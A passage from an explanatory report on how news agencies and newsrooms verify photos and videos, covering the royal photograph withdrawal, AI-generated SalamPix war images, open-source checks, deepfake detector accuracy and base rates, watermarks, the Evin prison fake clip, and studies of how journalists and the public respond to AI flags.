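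The agencies had not examined the picture closely before distributing it. Reuters described its own examination as a "post-publication review", and PA said it had issued the picture in good faith. They knew where the picture came from and seem to have taken that as sufficient evidence that nobody had altered it. Haste was less excusable than with the missile alert, because this was a family portrait from earlier in the week.

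*Kate Middleton photo fallout* (Kindelan, 2024) reports that Phil Chetwynd, AFP's global news director, said the agencies met once they realised the picture broke their rules. The four withdrawals on Sunday were therefore not independent findings. The agencies also asked the palace for the original, as The Daily Beast's *News Agency* reports, and AFP stopped treating the palace as a trusted source. The palace said it would not release the original.

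AP stressed that nobody was suggesting the picture was fake. Its rules allow minor changes such as cropping and toning but forbid even removing red-eye. In 2026, several agencies distributed pictures that did misrepresent events.

During the war between Iran and the US and Israel, the Belgian agency Belga tipped off ANP about pictures from SalamPix, an Iranian agency. ANP examined the files' metadata, ran forensic checks and removed about 1,000 pictures in early March. Its client RTL Nieuws, a Dutch news service, had already used three of them. SalamPix had supplied the French agency Abaca Press, which supplied other agencies. The pictures had also reached Der Spiegel, Süddeutsche Zeitung and DW. Agencies blocked SalamPix or told clients to remove its images.

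Der Spiegel asked a forensics company, Neuramancer, to examine five suspicious pictures. According to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, the company judged three of them likely to be AI-generated, including one of an Iranian aircraft carrier. It found traces of an AI image tool in a fourth, which supposedly showed an explosion in Tehran, and cleared the fifth. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, without labelling them.

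Some of the fakes were fairly crude. DW's fact-checkers found meaningless lettering on a wall in one picture and a gunman with two different shoes in another. Someone who zoomed in would have had a good chance of noticing. But the agencies approved suppliers rather than individual pictures, so once they had accepted SalamPix, they treated whatever it sent as verified.

Kaptur points out that, in theory, a fake has to get past every agency in the chain. If three agencies each missed one fake in ten and checked independently, only one fake in 1,000 would get past all three. But if the second and third accept whatever the first accepts, one in ten gets through.

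ANP blocked everything from SalamPix, so it probably removed some genuine pictures too. These false alarms would matter in a war where few photographers can work. But ANP no longer trusted the supplier and could hardly have checked all 1,000 pictures before acting.

### Bad sources, bad inferences and unclear responsibility

The Vinci hoax is the clearest example of a bad source because someone set out to deceive the agency. A source can also be honest but wrong, as the intelligence official may have been. In either case, journalists need evidence that does not depend on the source, which they can get by calling a phone number from their own records or asking an official who has separate information.

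The agencies were right about who had sent the royal photograph, and their main mistake was to conclude from this that it was unaltered. AP's editors made a similar mistake when they took "vetted" to mean "approved for this story". In February 2026, the German broadcaster ZDF made two mistakes in one report on immigration raids in the United States, according to eNCA's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images* (2026). It used one clip that was AI-generated and another that actually showed an arrest in Florida in 2022.

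Responsibility was least clear in the AP case. The reporter thought the decision belonged to the editors, while the editors thought Nixon had already made part of it. Under AP's procedure for eyewitness video, everyone is supposed to know in advance who gives the final sign-off. That procedure would have exposed this misunderstanding.

Bloomberg's handbook told staff to start by verifying that a release was authentic, but nothing forced them to do so before publishing. Bloomberg blamed the two journalists for breaking its procedures. The AMF was unconvinced, partly because the company had only cut their bonuses, by €1,500 and €1,000, and had given one of them a pay rise.

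Responsibility for the SalamPix pictures is still in dispute. Kaptur reports that some German magazines have asked agencies to accept full liability for any fakes that get through, and objects that this would give everyone else in the chain less reason to check. *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (2026), from the German picture agencies' association BVPA, also calls for shared responsibility. The association has an interest in the outcome, since its members would have to pay under the magazines' proposal. The objection is reasonable, but sharing responsibility did not make anyone check these pictures either, since each agency could assume that the one before it had.

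Staff can apply a ban on AI images only to pictures they recognise as AI-generated, so a ban does not solve this problem. The German news agency dpa generally prohibits AI-generated photos and videos in its news coverage (dpa, 2026), and its picture service was among those that carried SalamPix images.

### Corrections, withdrawals and kill notices

In a correction, a news agency changes a false statement and tells the audience what was wrong, but the rest of the item can stay in use. In a withdrawal, the agency removes the whole item from its own service. In a kill notice, it instructs its clients to remove the item from use as well. Agencies need kill notices because they cannot delete a picture from a newspaper's website.

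Agencies often combine these. In its notice about the royal photograph, AFP said it had withdrawn the picture from its systems and asked clients to remove it immediately from their online services. AP added in its own notice that "No replacement photo will be sent", so picture editors knew not to wait for a corrected version. Both agencies acted because the picture broke their standards, and they did not need proof that the scene was false.

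Deleting an item does not inform the people who have already seen it. Traders had acted on Bloomberg's Vinci headlines within minutes, so Bloomberg published corrections as well as removing the headlines. DW removed the SalamPix pictures and added a note to each article that had carried one.

AP was slower to acknowledge its error about Poland. It updated the story during the day, at one point adding the Ukrainian president's mistaken claim that Russia was to blame. Eventually it reported the Polish foreign ministry's statement that the missile was Russian-made. AP issued a formal correction the next day. Updating a story can make it accurate, but earlier readers may not learn that they were misinformed.

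For German publishers, a kill notice also has legal force. Agency privilege no longer protects a client that keeps using the picture, so the client has to remove it quickly. But no notice can recall the copies the public has shared. The royal photograph had almost 50 million views on X by the end of its first day.

### What correction records can show

An agency's corrections include only the errors that it noticed and admitted, so counting them is not a reliable way to measure its accuracy. The number of corrections is C = E × n × a, where E is the number of errors, n is the share the agency notices and a is the share of those it corrects publicly. If one agency makes 100 errors, notices half and corrects 80% of those, it publishes 40 corrections. If another makes 400 errors, notices a quarter and corrects 10% of those, it publishes only 10, despite making four times as many errors.

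Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, tried to measure newspaper errors by asking sources to check the stories they had contributed to. He summarises the results in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*. In a study of 22 American newspapers with Philip Meyer, sources found at least one error in more than 59% of local news and feature stories. Maier then followed 1,220 stories in which sources had found factual errors, and the newspapers had published corrections to 23 of them, slightly under 2%. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* adds that about 70% of the people he contacted replied, that they reported 2,615 factual errors, and that no newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed articles.

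Newspapers often did not know about the errors, since only about one source in ten had told them. But complaints made little difference. The newspapers corrected four of the 130 stories whose sources said they had complained, or about 3%, compared with 2% when nobody had complained.

The 59% figure needs some care because sources can be mistaken about their own stories, and they considered many of the errors too trivial to correct. A misspelt name counts as an error in this research, just as a false report of a missile strike would. The correction rate is better evidence here because it concerns what newspapers do once a story contains an error, although the triviality of many errors partly explains that rate too.

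Correction counts can also rise when an organisation becomes more honest about its errors. After the American broadcaster NPR adopted a stricter corrections policy in 2008, its website listed nearly as many errors in one month as in the previous two years. More careless reporting surely does not explain a more than twentyfold increase in the monthly rate. Ranking broadcasters by their published corrections would therefore have made NPR look less accurate because it had become stricter about correcting errors.

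None of these figures comes from a wire service. Agencies may notice a larger share of their serious errors, because thousands of journalists and officials read their alerts. The AP and Vinci errors came to light quickly for a similar reason. Routine agency stories have no such audience, so clients may copy a wrong date from one for years.

Newer figures on synthetic media have the same weakness. Kaptur cites a 2026 survey by Lars Bauernschmitt of the Hochschule Hannover, a German university, with 534 respondents from across the picture industry. In it, 23.6% of media outlets had unintentionally published AI-generated content, up from 18.6% a year earlier. The true share could be higher, because an outlet can report such a mistake only after discovering it. The increase could mean that outlets published more fakes, that they got better at finding them, or both. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt,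 2026), a running list of AI-related errors at news organisations, also includes only those that came to light.

Kaptur is more optimistic, estimating that the chain of agencies works for about 99.9% of images. It also argues that the chain almost always catches its own mistakes, as it did with SalamPix. The fakes that agencies have caught cannot establish either claim, because nobody knows how many they have missed. When DW reviewed older SalamPix pictures, it found deformed hands and other typical signs of AI in a protest scene dated November 2022, more than three years before the tip from Belga prompted anyone to check.

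## What open-source checks and AI detectors can each establish

A newsroom can check a supplier's claims about a picture or video in two ways. Its staff can use open-source intelligence (OSINT) methods to look for evidence outside the file, or they can have software analyse the file itself. An OSINT check can show that a real video is three years old or comes from another city. A detector or watermark reader can only help determine whether AI made or altered the file.

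### The steps of an open-source check

The closest thing to a common standard is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published the final edition in 2022 for people who investigate international crimes and human rights violations. Investigators who follow it analyse the source, the file and the content, then check whether the results are consistent.

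The producer with the fuel depot video would start by looking for the earliest copy. An image search on a few still frames may turn up a post from last year, which would end the check at once. Early copies also tend to be sharper, because platforms often compress uploads. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, investigated a set of clips that many people were sharing in blurry versions. The earliest copy it found, on Instagram, was much sharper, which made typical AI mistakes easier to see.

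OHCHR prefers "first copy found online" to "first copy online" because someone may have deleted the original, or shared it in a private messaging group before anyone posted it publicly. A search that finds no earlier copy therefore does not prove that footage is new, although finding an old copy does prove that it is old.

The producer would next try to identify the uploader by reading the account's earlier posts to see whether its owner seems to live near the depot, and by looking for ties to anyone with an interest in the story. Often the person behind an account remains unknown. OHCHR does not reject an item for this reason, because investigators can authenticate it in other ways. AP is stricter and requires its staff to find whoever shot the footage.

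The producer would establish the place, a process investigators call geolocation, by matching fixed features such as storage tanks, a chimney or a bend in the road with maps and satellite images. Establishing the date and time, or chronolocation, relies on details that change, such as weather, leaves and shadows. On level ground, an object of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(α), where α is the sun's angle above the horizon. If a ten-metre lamp post casts a ten-metre shadow, the sun is at 45 degrees. It reaches that angle at most twice a day, and the direction of the shadow shows whether it was morning or afternoon. The same shadow recurs on other dates, so shadows help more with the hour than the day. Weather records can rule out some of the remaining days.

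The producer would then look for independent footage, such as the same column of smoke from the other side of town. Ten accounts that post the same clip count as one source, and OHCHR warns about this kind of circular reporting. Other public records can help too. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) mentions flight and ship trackers and a munitions database that investigators can compare with weapons visible in footage.

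Each step needs a record, because posts disappear and a colleague may have to repeat the check. For evidence in court, OHCHR sets a minimum of the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. It also recommends a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Investigators keep one untouched copy and work on another. A producer on deadline could at least save the address, a screenshot and the original file in under a minute.

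Finally, a second person reviews the work. OHCHR recommends peer review only in a footnote, and only where circumstances and confidentiality allow. Check First's *Our review process for OSINT operations* describes a much more demanding system. Two staff members separately assess a draft against an 18-item checklist covering quality, accuracy, sampling and bias, and attribution. The draft then goes to two outside auditors. There isn't time for all this before an evening bulletin, but a colleague who had not worked on the fuel depot video could check on the map whether the tanks match.

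PITG argues that journalists need their own protocol. I find that persuasive, because the Berkeley Protocol was written with courts in mind and gives little help to someone who has time for only two of its steps. On deadline, the search for an earlier copy should probably come first, because it takes a minute or two and can settle the question, while geolocation can take hours and may only confirm that the depot is the right one.

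### Where open-source checks go wrong

*Open Source Information's Blind Spots* (McDermott, Koenig and Murray, 2021) warns of bias both when investigators look for material and when they interpret it. Some crimes, regions and groups leave far fewer traces online than others. CIR's *The challenges of open source research in conflict zones* gives the example of Afghanistan, where limits on the media reduce the material about some incidents and make details harder to confirm. The lack of a second video is therefore weaker evidence against a claim there than it would be in central London, where dozens of people would film a large explosion.

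Investigators now have less footage and satellite imagery from some wars. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *When seeing is no longer believing*, summarises interviews in which Alison Killing of the Financial Times said that open-source footage from Iran and Gaza had dropped dramatically compared with Syria and Ukraine. In April 2026, the satellite company Planet Labs also stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East, so a desk that covers Iran may not be able to confirm an event with next-day images, as Reuters did with the mudslide in Japan.

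Investigators can also misread what they find. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Part One* describes how people who start with a fixed hypothesis may dismiss or overlook material that contradicts it. A producer who already believes a drone hit the depot will probably search for "drone" and "depot", and may take a bright speck in the video for the drone.

After the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City on October 17, 2023, news organisations examined the same bystander footage and reached conflicting conclusions. Abu-Fadel reports that AP amended its visual investigation when new videos appeared, though it stood by its broader assessment. CNN added an editor's note, and The New York Times acknowledged problems with its early coverage. The disagreement shows that skilled teams can follow similar methods and still reach different conclusions. It does not prove that anyone was biased, because thin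 evidence can support several readings. A reviewer who does not know the first person's conclusion is less likely to simply confirm it.

### What a detector score means

A detector usually produces a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold, often 0.5, turns the score into a verdict. The natural reading of a 0.7 score, that the item has a 70% chance of being fake, is correct only if the detector is calibrated and the newsroom's items resemble those the developers used for calibration. With a calibrated detector, about 70% of the items that score 0.7 are fake.

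Many detectors fall short of this. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 tools on 100 deliberately difficult images. Some tools were good at scoring fakes above genuine images but had a badly placed threshold. Suppose a detector scores every fake between 0.3 and 0.4 and every genuine image between 0.1 and 0.2. It separates the two groups perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it passes every fake as real.

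A single accuracy figure can also make a detector look better than it is. Of the 100 images, 79 were fake, so a program that labeled every image fake would have been right 79% of the time. A newsroom choosing a detector should ask what share of fakes it catches and what share of genuine items it wrongly flags.

Scores from different tools may not measure the same thing. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, tested three free classifiers. Two, DecopyAI and FaceOnLive, report how likely an image is to be fake. The third, Bitmind, reports confidence in its verdict, so a score of 90% can accompany a verdict of "real". The researchers also found that a tool could report high confidence when it had missed a fake.

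Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, write that a detection score such as 73% is hard to evaluate unless the user knows whether the tool tests for the technique that produced the fake. A tool that tests for AI manipulation may miss a manual edit.

### Accuracy on recent fakes

Researchers have known for years that detectors do worse outside the laboratory. CJR cites a 2023 review that found audio detectors performed much worse on recordings unlike their training examples. CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (May 2025) reported a study in which even the best models detected AI-generated content only about two-thirds of the time. In that article, Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, explained that detectors go out of date when they have not been trained on new types of AI output.

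The most relevant recent test for newsrooms is *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It ran 24 tools on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as supposed evidence of news events, and on 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers accepted an image as fake only if they had specific evidence, such as the creator's admission, the original photograph or a published investigation. The figures below are for images tested without the surrounding text of the post.

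| Tools | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (average of 10) | 28% | 12% |
| Language models specialised in forensics (average of 6) | 39% | 18% |
| General-purpose language models (average of 8) | 52% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best overall | 60% | 2% |

The visual detectors did much better on older benchmarks. One averaged 95% balanced accuracy across eight of them but only 61% on this one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine images accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

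The general-purpose models relied partly on general knowledge about the world. One of them, Kimi K3, flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, citing odd letters and flames but also that the sign had survived the wildfire. Such knowledge is much less useful in breaking news, when nobody yet knows what survived. The models may also have seen some of the fakes in training. But the researchers gave them only the image and allowed little or no step-by-step reasoning, so an assistant that can reason at length and search the web might do better.

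Yu and colleagues could include only fakes that someone had already exposed. Unexposed fakes are probably harder to detect, which would make the true catch rates lower than the measured ones. Most of the genuine photographs came from a known photographer or an archive, so the false-alarm rates may be higher for shaky, compressed phone footage.

How often a detector wrongly flags genuine photographs depends heavily on its training data. *SSAFE* (2026) reports a test on genuine photographs from recent smartphones and photo-sharing sites, with four sets of training data. The share correctly accepted as genuine ranged from 30% to 98%. The smallest set, with 10,000 images, gave the best result, while a set of 288,000 gave 66%. A newsroom therefore can't judge a detector's reliability by the amount of data it was trained on.

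Small edits were the hardest for the tools to catch. Yu and colleagues found the original photographs for 20 edited images. In 17 of these pairs, most tools accepted both versions as genuine. In one case, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 tools both accepted the original and flagged the edit. Henk van Ess, a verification specialist whom Abu-Fadel quotes, calls such pictures "hybrid AI" and gives the example of a changed badge on a soldier's uniform, which can make a different army seem responsible for what the picture shows.

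Running several detectors helps only to a limited extent because they often miss the same fakes. At least three-quarters of the tools were wrong on 222 of the 600 fakes (37%). A different kind of tool can catch some of these misses. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten visual detectors missed. But a desk that treats an item as suspect whenever either of two tools flags it also gets both tools' false alarms. Adding a visual detector to a general-purpose model in this way improved balanced accuracy in only 35 of 80 combinations.

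An experienced person can still beat some of these tools. In the study by Rettinger and colleagues, an investigator with a law-enforcement background judged 150 images by eye, using only zoom, and got 94% right. The best of the three free classifiers got 79% right. All three missed all ten fakes from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars. When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time. These results come from one person, and many of the fakes came from older generators whose mistakes are easier to see, so I would not expect a tired producer to reach 94% on fakes made in 2026.

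### A genuine photograph marked as manipulated

Rettinger and colleagues also tested three forensic programs that produce heat maps users must interpret themselves. One was InVID & WeVerify, a browser plug-in for checking images and videos. Its methods include error level analysis, which resaves an image at a known compression level and maps how much each part changes. A pasted-in object may change more or less than its surroundings.

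One of the test images was a genuine, unaltered photograph with a brightly coloured object in front of a contrasting background. Error level analysis and several compression tests all highlighted overlapping parts of it, and the investigator interpreted the maps as signs of manipulation. The plug-in's documentation advises users to rely on agreement between several methods, but here the methods agreed because they all reacted to the same harmless colour contrast. Agreement is much stronger evidence when the methods would fail for different reasons.

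This was a laboratory case, and no newsroom lost a story over it, but the error was not isolated. With this plug-in, the study correctly accepted only 14 of 37 genuine photographs, some of which had ordinary edits. The same plug-in caught 87% of the fakes, more than any of the other five tools, so a news desk that looked only at that figure would have chosen the tool that was worst at accepting genuine photographs. A false alarm of this kind is usually easier to overturn with outside evidence than with more software. The photographer's original file, or a second picture of the same scene from another angle, would be enough.

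### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

Suppose a detector catches 85% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real items. A desk runs it on 1,000 items, of which 50 (5%) are fake. On average, the detector flags 42.5 of the fakes and 95 of the 950 real items, so only 42.5 of its 137.5 flags (31%) are correct. Of the 862.5 items it doesn't flag, 7.5 are fake, or just under 1%.

Now suppose that half of the 1,000 items are fake, as might happen with anonymous clips in the first hour of a war. The detector flags 425 fakes and 50 real items, so 89% of its flags are right. But it also passes 75 fakes along with 450 real items, so 14% of the unflagged items are fake. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but the desk should now doubt that unflagged items are real, whereas at the low base rate it should doubt that flagged items are fake.

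In general, with H for the share of fakes that the tool flags, F for the share of real items that it flags and b for the base rate:

- share of flags that are right = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]
- share of unflagged items that are fake = b(1 − H) / [b(1 − H) + (1 − b)(1 − F)]

The example is generous to the detector. The table applies the same formulas to the results from Yu and colleagues.

| Tool | Base rate | Flags that are right | Unflagged items that are fake |
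|---|---|---|---|
| Example detector | 5% | 31% | 0.9% |
| Example detector | 50% | 89% | 14% |
| Average visual detector | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| Average visual detector | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% | 97% | 29% |

When half the items are fake, an item that the average visual detector does not flag still has a 45% chance of being fake, so the check gives the desk almost no information. Gemini's flags are much more reliable, but it misses many fakes.

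Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms in a large feed. If nearly all of DW's 140,000 daily agency images are genuine, a tool with Gemini's false-alarm rate of 1.57% would wrongly flag about 2,200 a day, too many to check properly.

No editor knows the exact base rate of fakes, but an OSINT check can show whether a particular item is more or less likely to be one. If a desk has spoken to the person who filmed a video and has the original file, it might put the chance of a fake at 1%. A flag from the example detector would raise that to only about 8%. If the desk knows nothing about the uploader and starts from 50%, the same flag raises the chance to 89%. The detector's score should therefore come with a note of what else the desk knows about the item.

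### What a watermark reading means

A positive watermark reading is far stronger evidence of AI use than a high detector score, but finding no watermark is only weak evidence of authenticity. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of a desk's items are fake, and that a watermark detection tool finds a watermark in 40% of the fakes and wrongly reports one in 0.1% of real items. If the tool finds a watermark, the chance that the item is fake rises from 20% to 99%. If it finds none, the chance falls only to 13%.

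People sometimes forget to remove visible marks. Alimardani and Gregory describe fake videos of missile strikes on Tel Aviv that still had the watermark of Google's video generator, Veo. But these marks are easy to crop out. In tests by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a post with a picture of a train because of a watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. When the researchers cropped out the mark, the model accepted the picture as plausible news footage. On 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, the general-purpose models' average catch rate fell by 45 percentage points. A desk should therefore run its tools on the whole post as well as on the picture.

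A watermark shows that someone used an AI tool, but the scene may still be real, because sharpening or brightening a genuine photograph with AI can also leave a watermark. Tech Policy Press' *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* discusses AI-enhanced images of real women caught up in Iran's crackdown. An editor who concluded from traces of AI that the women were invented would raise a serious false alarm. The right response to such traces is to look for the unenhanced original.

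### The Evin prison video

On June 23, 2025, during a 12-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. BBC's *'I thought it was the end of my life'* describes satellite images, witness accounts and verified footage of the attack, and Iranian authorities say that 80 people died. A six-second black-and-white clip, apparently from a security camera, seemed to show the explosion at the prison gate, but newsrooms still had to decide whether it was authentic.

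*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, traces how the clip spread. Human Rights Watch reported that the strikes took place between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. Tehran time. The X account @KarNiloufar posted the clip at 12:05, before the strikes had ended. The account belonged to a covert network of more than 50 fake profiles that urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

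The forensics company GetReal traced the earliest version to a Telegram channel called "Iran Human Rights Society", according to *Video of explosion at Iran's Evin Prison suspected of AI manipulation* (2025), a report by Australia's ABC carried by NZCity. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Citizen Lab team's account, since that team was tracing posts on X. Neither investigation could be sure that the earliest copy it found online was the first.

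Most people probably saw the clip because Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared it on X with the words "Viva la libertad, carajo!" Baig and Kietzmann report that The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD all featured or mentioned the clip, then deleted it and added notes to their coverage. Saar had not filmed the clip, and his post did not show where he had got it, though it may have looked like official confirmation.

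A location check would not have exposed the fake. The gate in the clip matched the real gate of Evin prison, as anyone could confirm on Google Street View, and Israel had in fact hit that gate. Independent videos of smoke over the prison confirmed that the attack happened, but they did not show that the clip was real.

Detectors did not settle the question. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of GetReal, told ABC that the clip's quality was too poor for the company's models to analyze properly. The poor quality also made the clip more believable, because it is normal for security cameras.

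Investigators exposed the clip by checking dates. They found an older photograph of the gate that matched the first frame, down to missing tiles on the left side of the entrance. The shrubs were bare in both images, but the attack was in June, and pictures of the real damage showed bushes covered in leaves. Baig and Kietzmann traced the photograph to an X post from January 2023, while Alimardani and Gregory refer to an article from 2021, both long before the attack. For the clip to be genuine, a security camera would have had to film from exactly the photographer's position, and the same branches would have had to be bare in midsummer.

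Other details also suggested that the clip was AI-generated. The straight lines of a door wobbled after the explosion, and a label in the corner read "CAMERA 07" in English. CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* mentions an incorrect sign above the door. Farid thought someone had probably used an AI tool to turn the old photograph into a video. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of experts run by the human rights organisation WITNESS, supported the finding that the clip was probably AI-generated.

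BBC Persian called the clip fabricated, while Farid and DW's fact-checkers said only that it was "likely" fabricated. CBS News noted that neither Israeli nor Iranian officials had commented on its authenticity. Nobody has admitted making the clip, so a little doubt remains about how it was made. But it is almost certainly not a recording of the attack, because it matches the old photograph so closely.

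Who made the clip is less certain. Fittarelli and colleagues think an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, most likely ran the network. They argue that the timing of the post points to preparation before the attack. The timing alone is not conclusive, because the clip appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, which may be long enough to animate a photograph. Other evidence strengthens their case, including a professionally edited second video that the network posted within an hour of the last strike.

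An editor who asked what month it was in the picture before broadcasting the clip might have noticed the bare shrubs within a minute. Finding the old photograph would have taken longer because, as Baig and Kietzmann note, the poor quality and the change from colour to black and white made image searches harder. With the minister's post as the only apparent source, the bare shrubs were reason enough to hold the clip.

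In a similar case from the same war, investigators never settled whether a video was authentic. On June 15, Iranian state media circulated a video of a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran, with a wrecked six-storey building and burst water pipes. Alimardani and Gregory report that some of the Rapid Response Force's detectors found evidence of AI and its experts saw physical inconsistencies, but BBC Verify and Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery. The video was a recording of a security-camera screen and had no metadata, so investigators had little else to examine. They had confirmed the strike and its casualties by other means, so an editor could report both without using the video.

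## How people respond when an AI tool flags an item

Suppose the detector flags the fuel depot video as probably synthetic instead of clearing it. Some researchers worry that people obey flags too readily, in which case the producer may drop a genuine video. Others find that people discount flags, in which case the producer may broadcast a fake despite a correct warning. Experiments support both concerns, and some support both at once.

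### Journalists with a detector to hand

The study closest to newsroom work is "Dungeons & Deepfakes" (2024), by Saniat Sohrawardi, Andrea Hickerson and colleagues. In it, 24 US journalists role-played breaking-news scenarios in a format borrowed from the game Dungeons & Dragons, according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*. The journalists chose how to check each video and whether to publish, and they could use DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for journalists.

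The journalists tended to try their usual methods first, such as contacting established sources. They turned to the detector when those methods failed or time ran short. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have a large social or political impact. A few relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression.

Scott Morgan, the first reporter to try an early version of the game, described it in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. In one scenario, Elon Musk's verified account announced that he was leaving Tesla. Morgan tried to phone the company, called an imaginary contact there, and noticed that the supposed successor's account had posted only once. Throughout, three buttons on the screen let him publish the story as real, publish it as fake, or publish nothing. The retweets kept increasing while he hesitated, and he held the story until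 a later tweet said the account had been hacked.

In the next two scenarios, Morgan ran videos through DeFake, which rated both as probably fake. He agreed, but wrote that he had mostly trusted his gut feeling that the circumstances seemed suspicious, so he might have made the same decisions without the tool. The same problem affects the finding about first impressions, because a flag may not change the verdict of a journalist who already doubts a video. The flag can still do harm if it leads the journalist to stop checking.

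The study is too small to show how common over-reliance is. Even if the 24 participants were a random sample and "a few" meant three of them, the share among all US journalists could plausibly be from 3% to 32%. The players may also have been unusually suspicious, since Morgan said he expected fakes in a game like this. But the researchers advised against releasing such detectors until journalists better understood the detectors' limits, even though they had reason to hope their own tool would do well.

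The team also ran the role-play with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, journalists' use of the tool depended on time pressure, the story's likely impact and whether there was explicit suspicion about the video. Automation bias and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) were both common. Role-play is good at showing when journalists reach for a detector, but much less useful for comparing how much they rely on it in different countries, because newsrooms differ in many other ways.

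### Answers before and after a prediction

*Diverse Misinformation* (2022) summarises a 2022 study of deepfake videos by Matthew Groh and colleagues. In one part, 9,492 participants guessed whether videos were fake, then saw a detection model's estimate of the likelihood and could revise their answers. Participants were right 66% of the time on their own and 73% after seeing the model's estimate. The model alone was right 65% of the time.

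People and the model made different kinds of mistakes, so each could improve on the other. But Groh and colleagues found that the model's wrong predictions often made participants less accurate. The seven-point gain is therefore a net figure. It would have been the same if, for example, the predictions had corrected 12 answers in every 100 and spoiled 5.

*Is this real?*, a later comparison of people and machines, notes that Groh and colleagues tested only videos, some of which showed well-known politicians. The University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026) reports that AI programs were up to 97% accurate on photographs of faces, while participants could not identify the fakes. With videos, participants did better than the programs. On that evidence, an editor should give more weight to a flag on a portrait than to one on a video. However, the 97% comes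 from a laboratory test, and the visual detectors that Yu and colleagues tested did far worse on images that had circulated online.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, tested how people respond to flags that carry no information. They had 390 Americans judge 32 photographs of faces with each of two supposed AI detectors. They told participants that one detector wrongly flagged 3% of real images and the other 30%. In fact there was no AI, and half of the verdicts were wrong. About half the participants had first read two examples of the harm that synthetic images can do.

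| Read about harm first | Stated false-alarm rate | "Synthetic" verdicts followed | "Real" verdicts followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3% | 59% | 67% |
| No | 30% | 53% | 74% |
| Yes | 3% | 57% | 70% |
| Yes | 30% | 63% | 72% |

Participants seemed to discount flags. They rejected about four in ten, and followed "real" verdicts more often than flags. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to distrust, since participants rated their trust in both detectors below the middle of a seven-point scale.

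But the same figures also show that people followed a worthless tool. Averaged over the four rows, participants called an image synthetic 58% of the time when the supposed AI had flagged it and 29% of the time when it had not. Half the images were fake in either case, so the flag itself must explain most of that difference. Participants' lower rate of following flags could also come from a general tendency to call images real, unrelated to AI. The experiment had no group that judged the images without a detector, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

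Participants made little use of the stated false-alarm rates. Suppose a detector catches 85% of fakes and half the images are fake. By the base-rate calculation in the previous section, 97% of its flags would be right with a 3% false-alarm rate, and 74% with a 30% rate. Participants who had not read about harm followed flags from the better detector only six percentage points more often than flags from the worse one. Those who had read about harm followed the worse detector's flags more often than the better one's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this second group preferred a tool that erred on the side of caution. They may be right, but reading the examples of harm had not made these participants rate the risk any higher.

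*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* helps explain why the responses were so crude. In that experiment, warning labels did not help people look more closely at a video and see its irregularities for themselves. People who cannot see what is wrong must either trust the warning or dismiss it, perhaps as politically biased. Newsroom staff can also look for evidence outside the file.

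### True headlines marked false

A wrong flag can make people doubt accurate news. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, a third saw fact-checks by people, and a fourth could choose whether to open ChatGPT's answers. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

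ChatGPT 3.5 correctly marked 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two. It did far worse on true headlines, marking three as true and four as false, and was unsure about the remaining 13. The model is now old, so its mistakes are little evidence of how current models perform, but people's reactions to those mistakes are still informative.

When ChatGPT wrongly marked a true headline as false, belief in the headline fell by 12.75 percentage points compared with the group that saw no fact-checks. When ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points. No other change in belief was statistically significant. Overall, people who had to see ChatGPT's answers were no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

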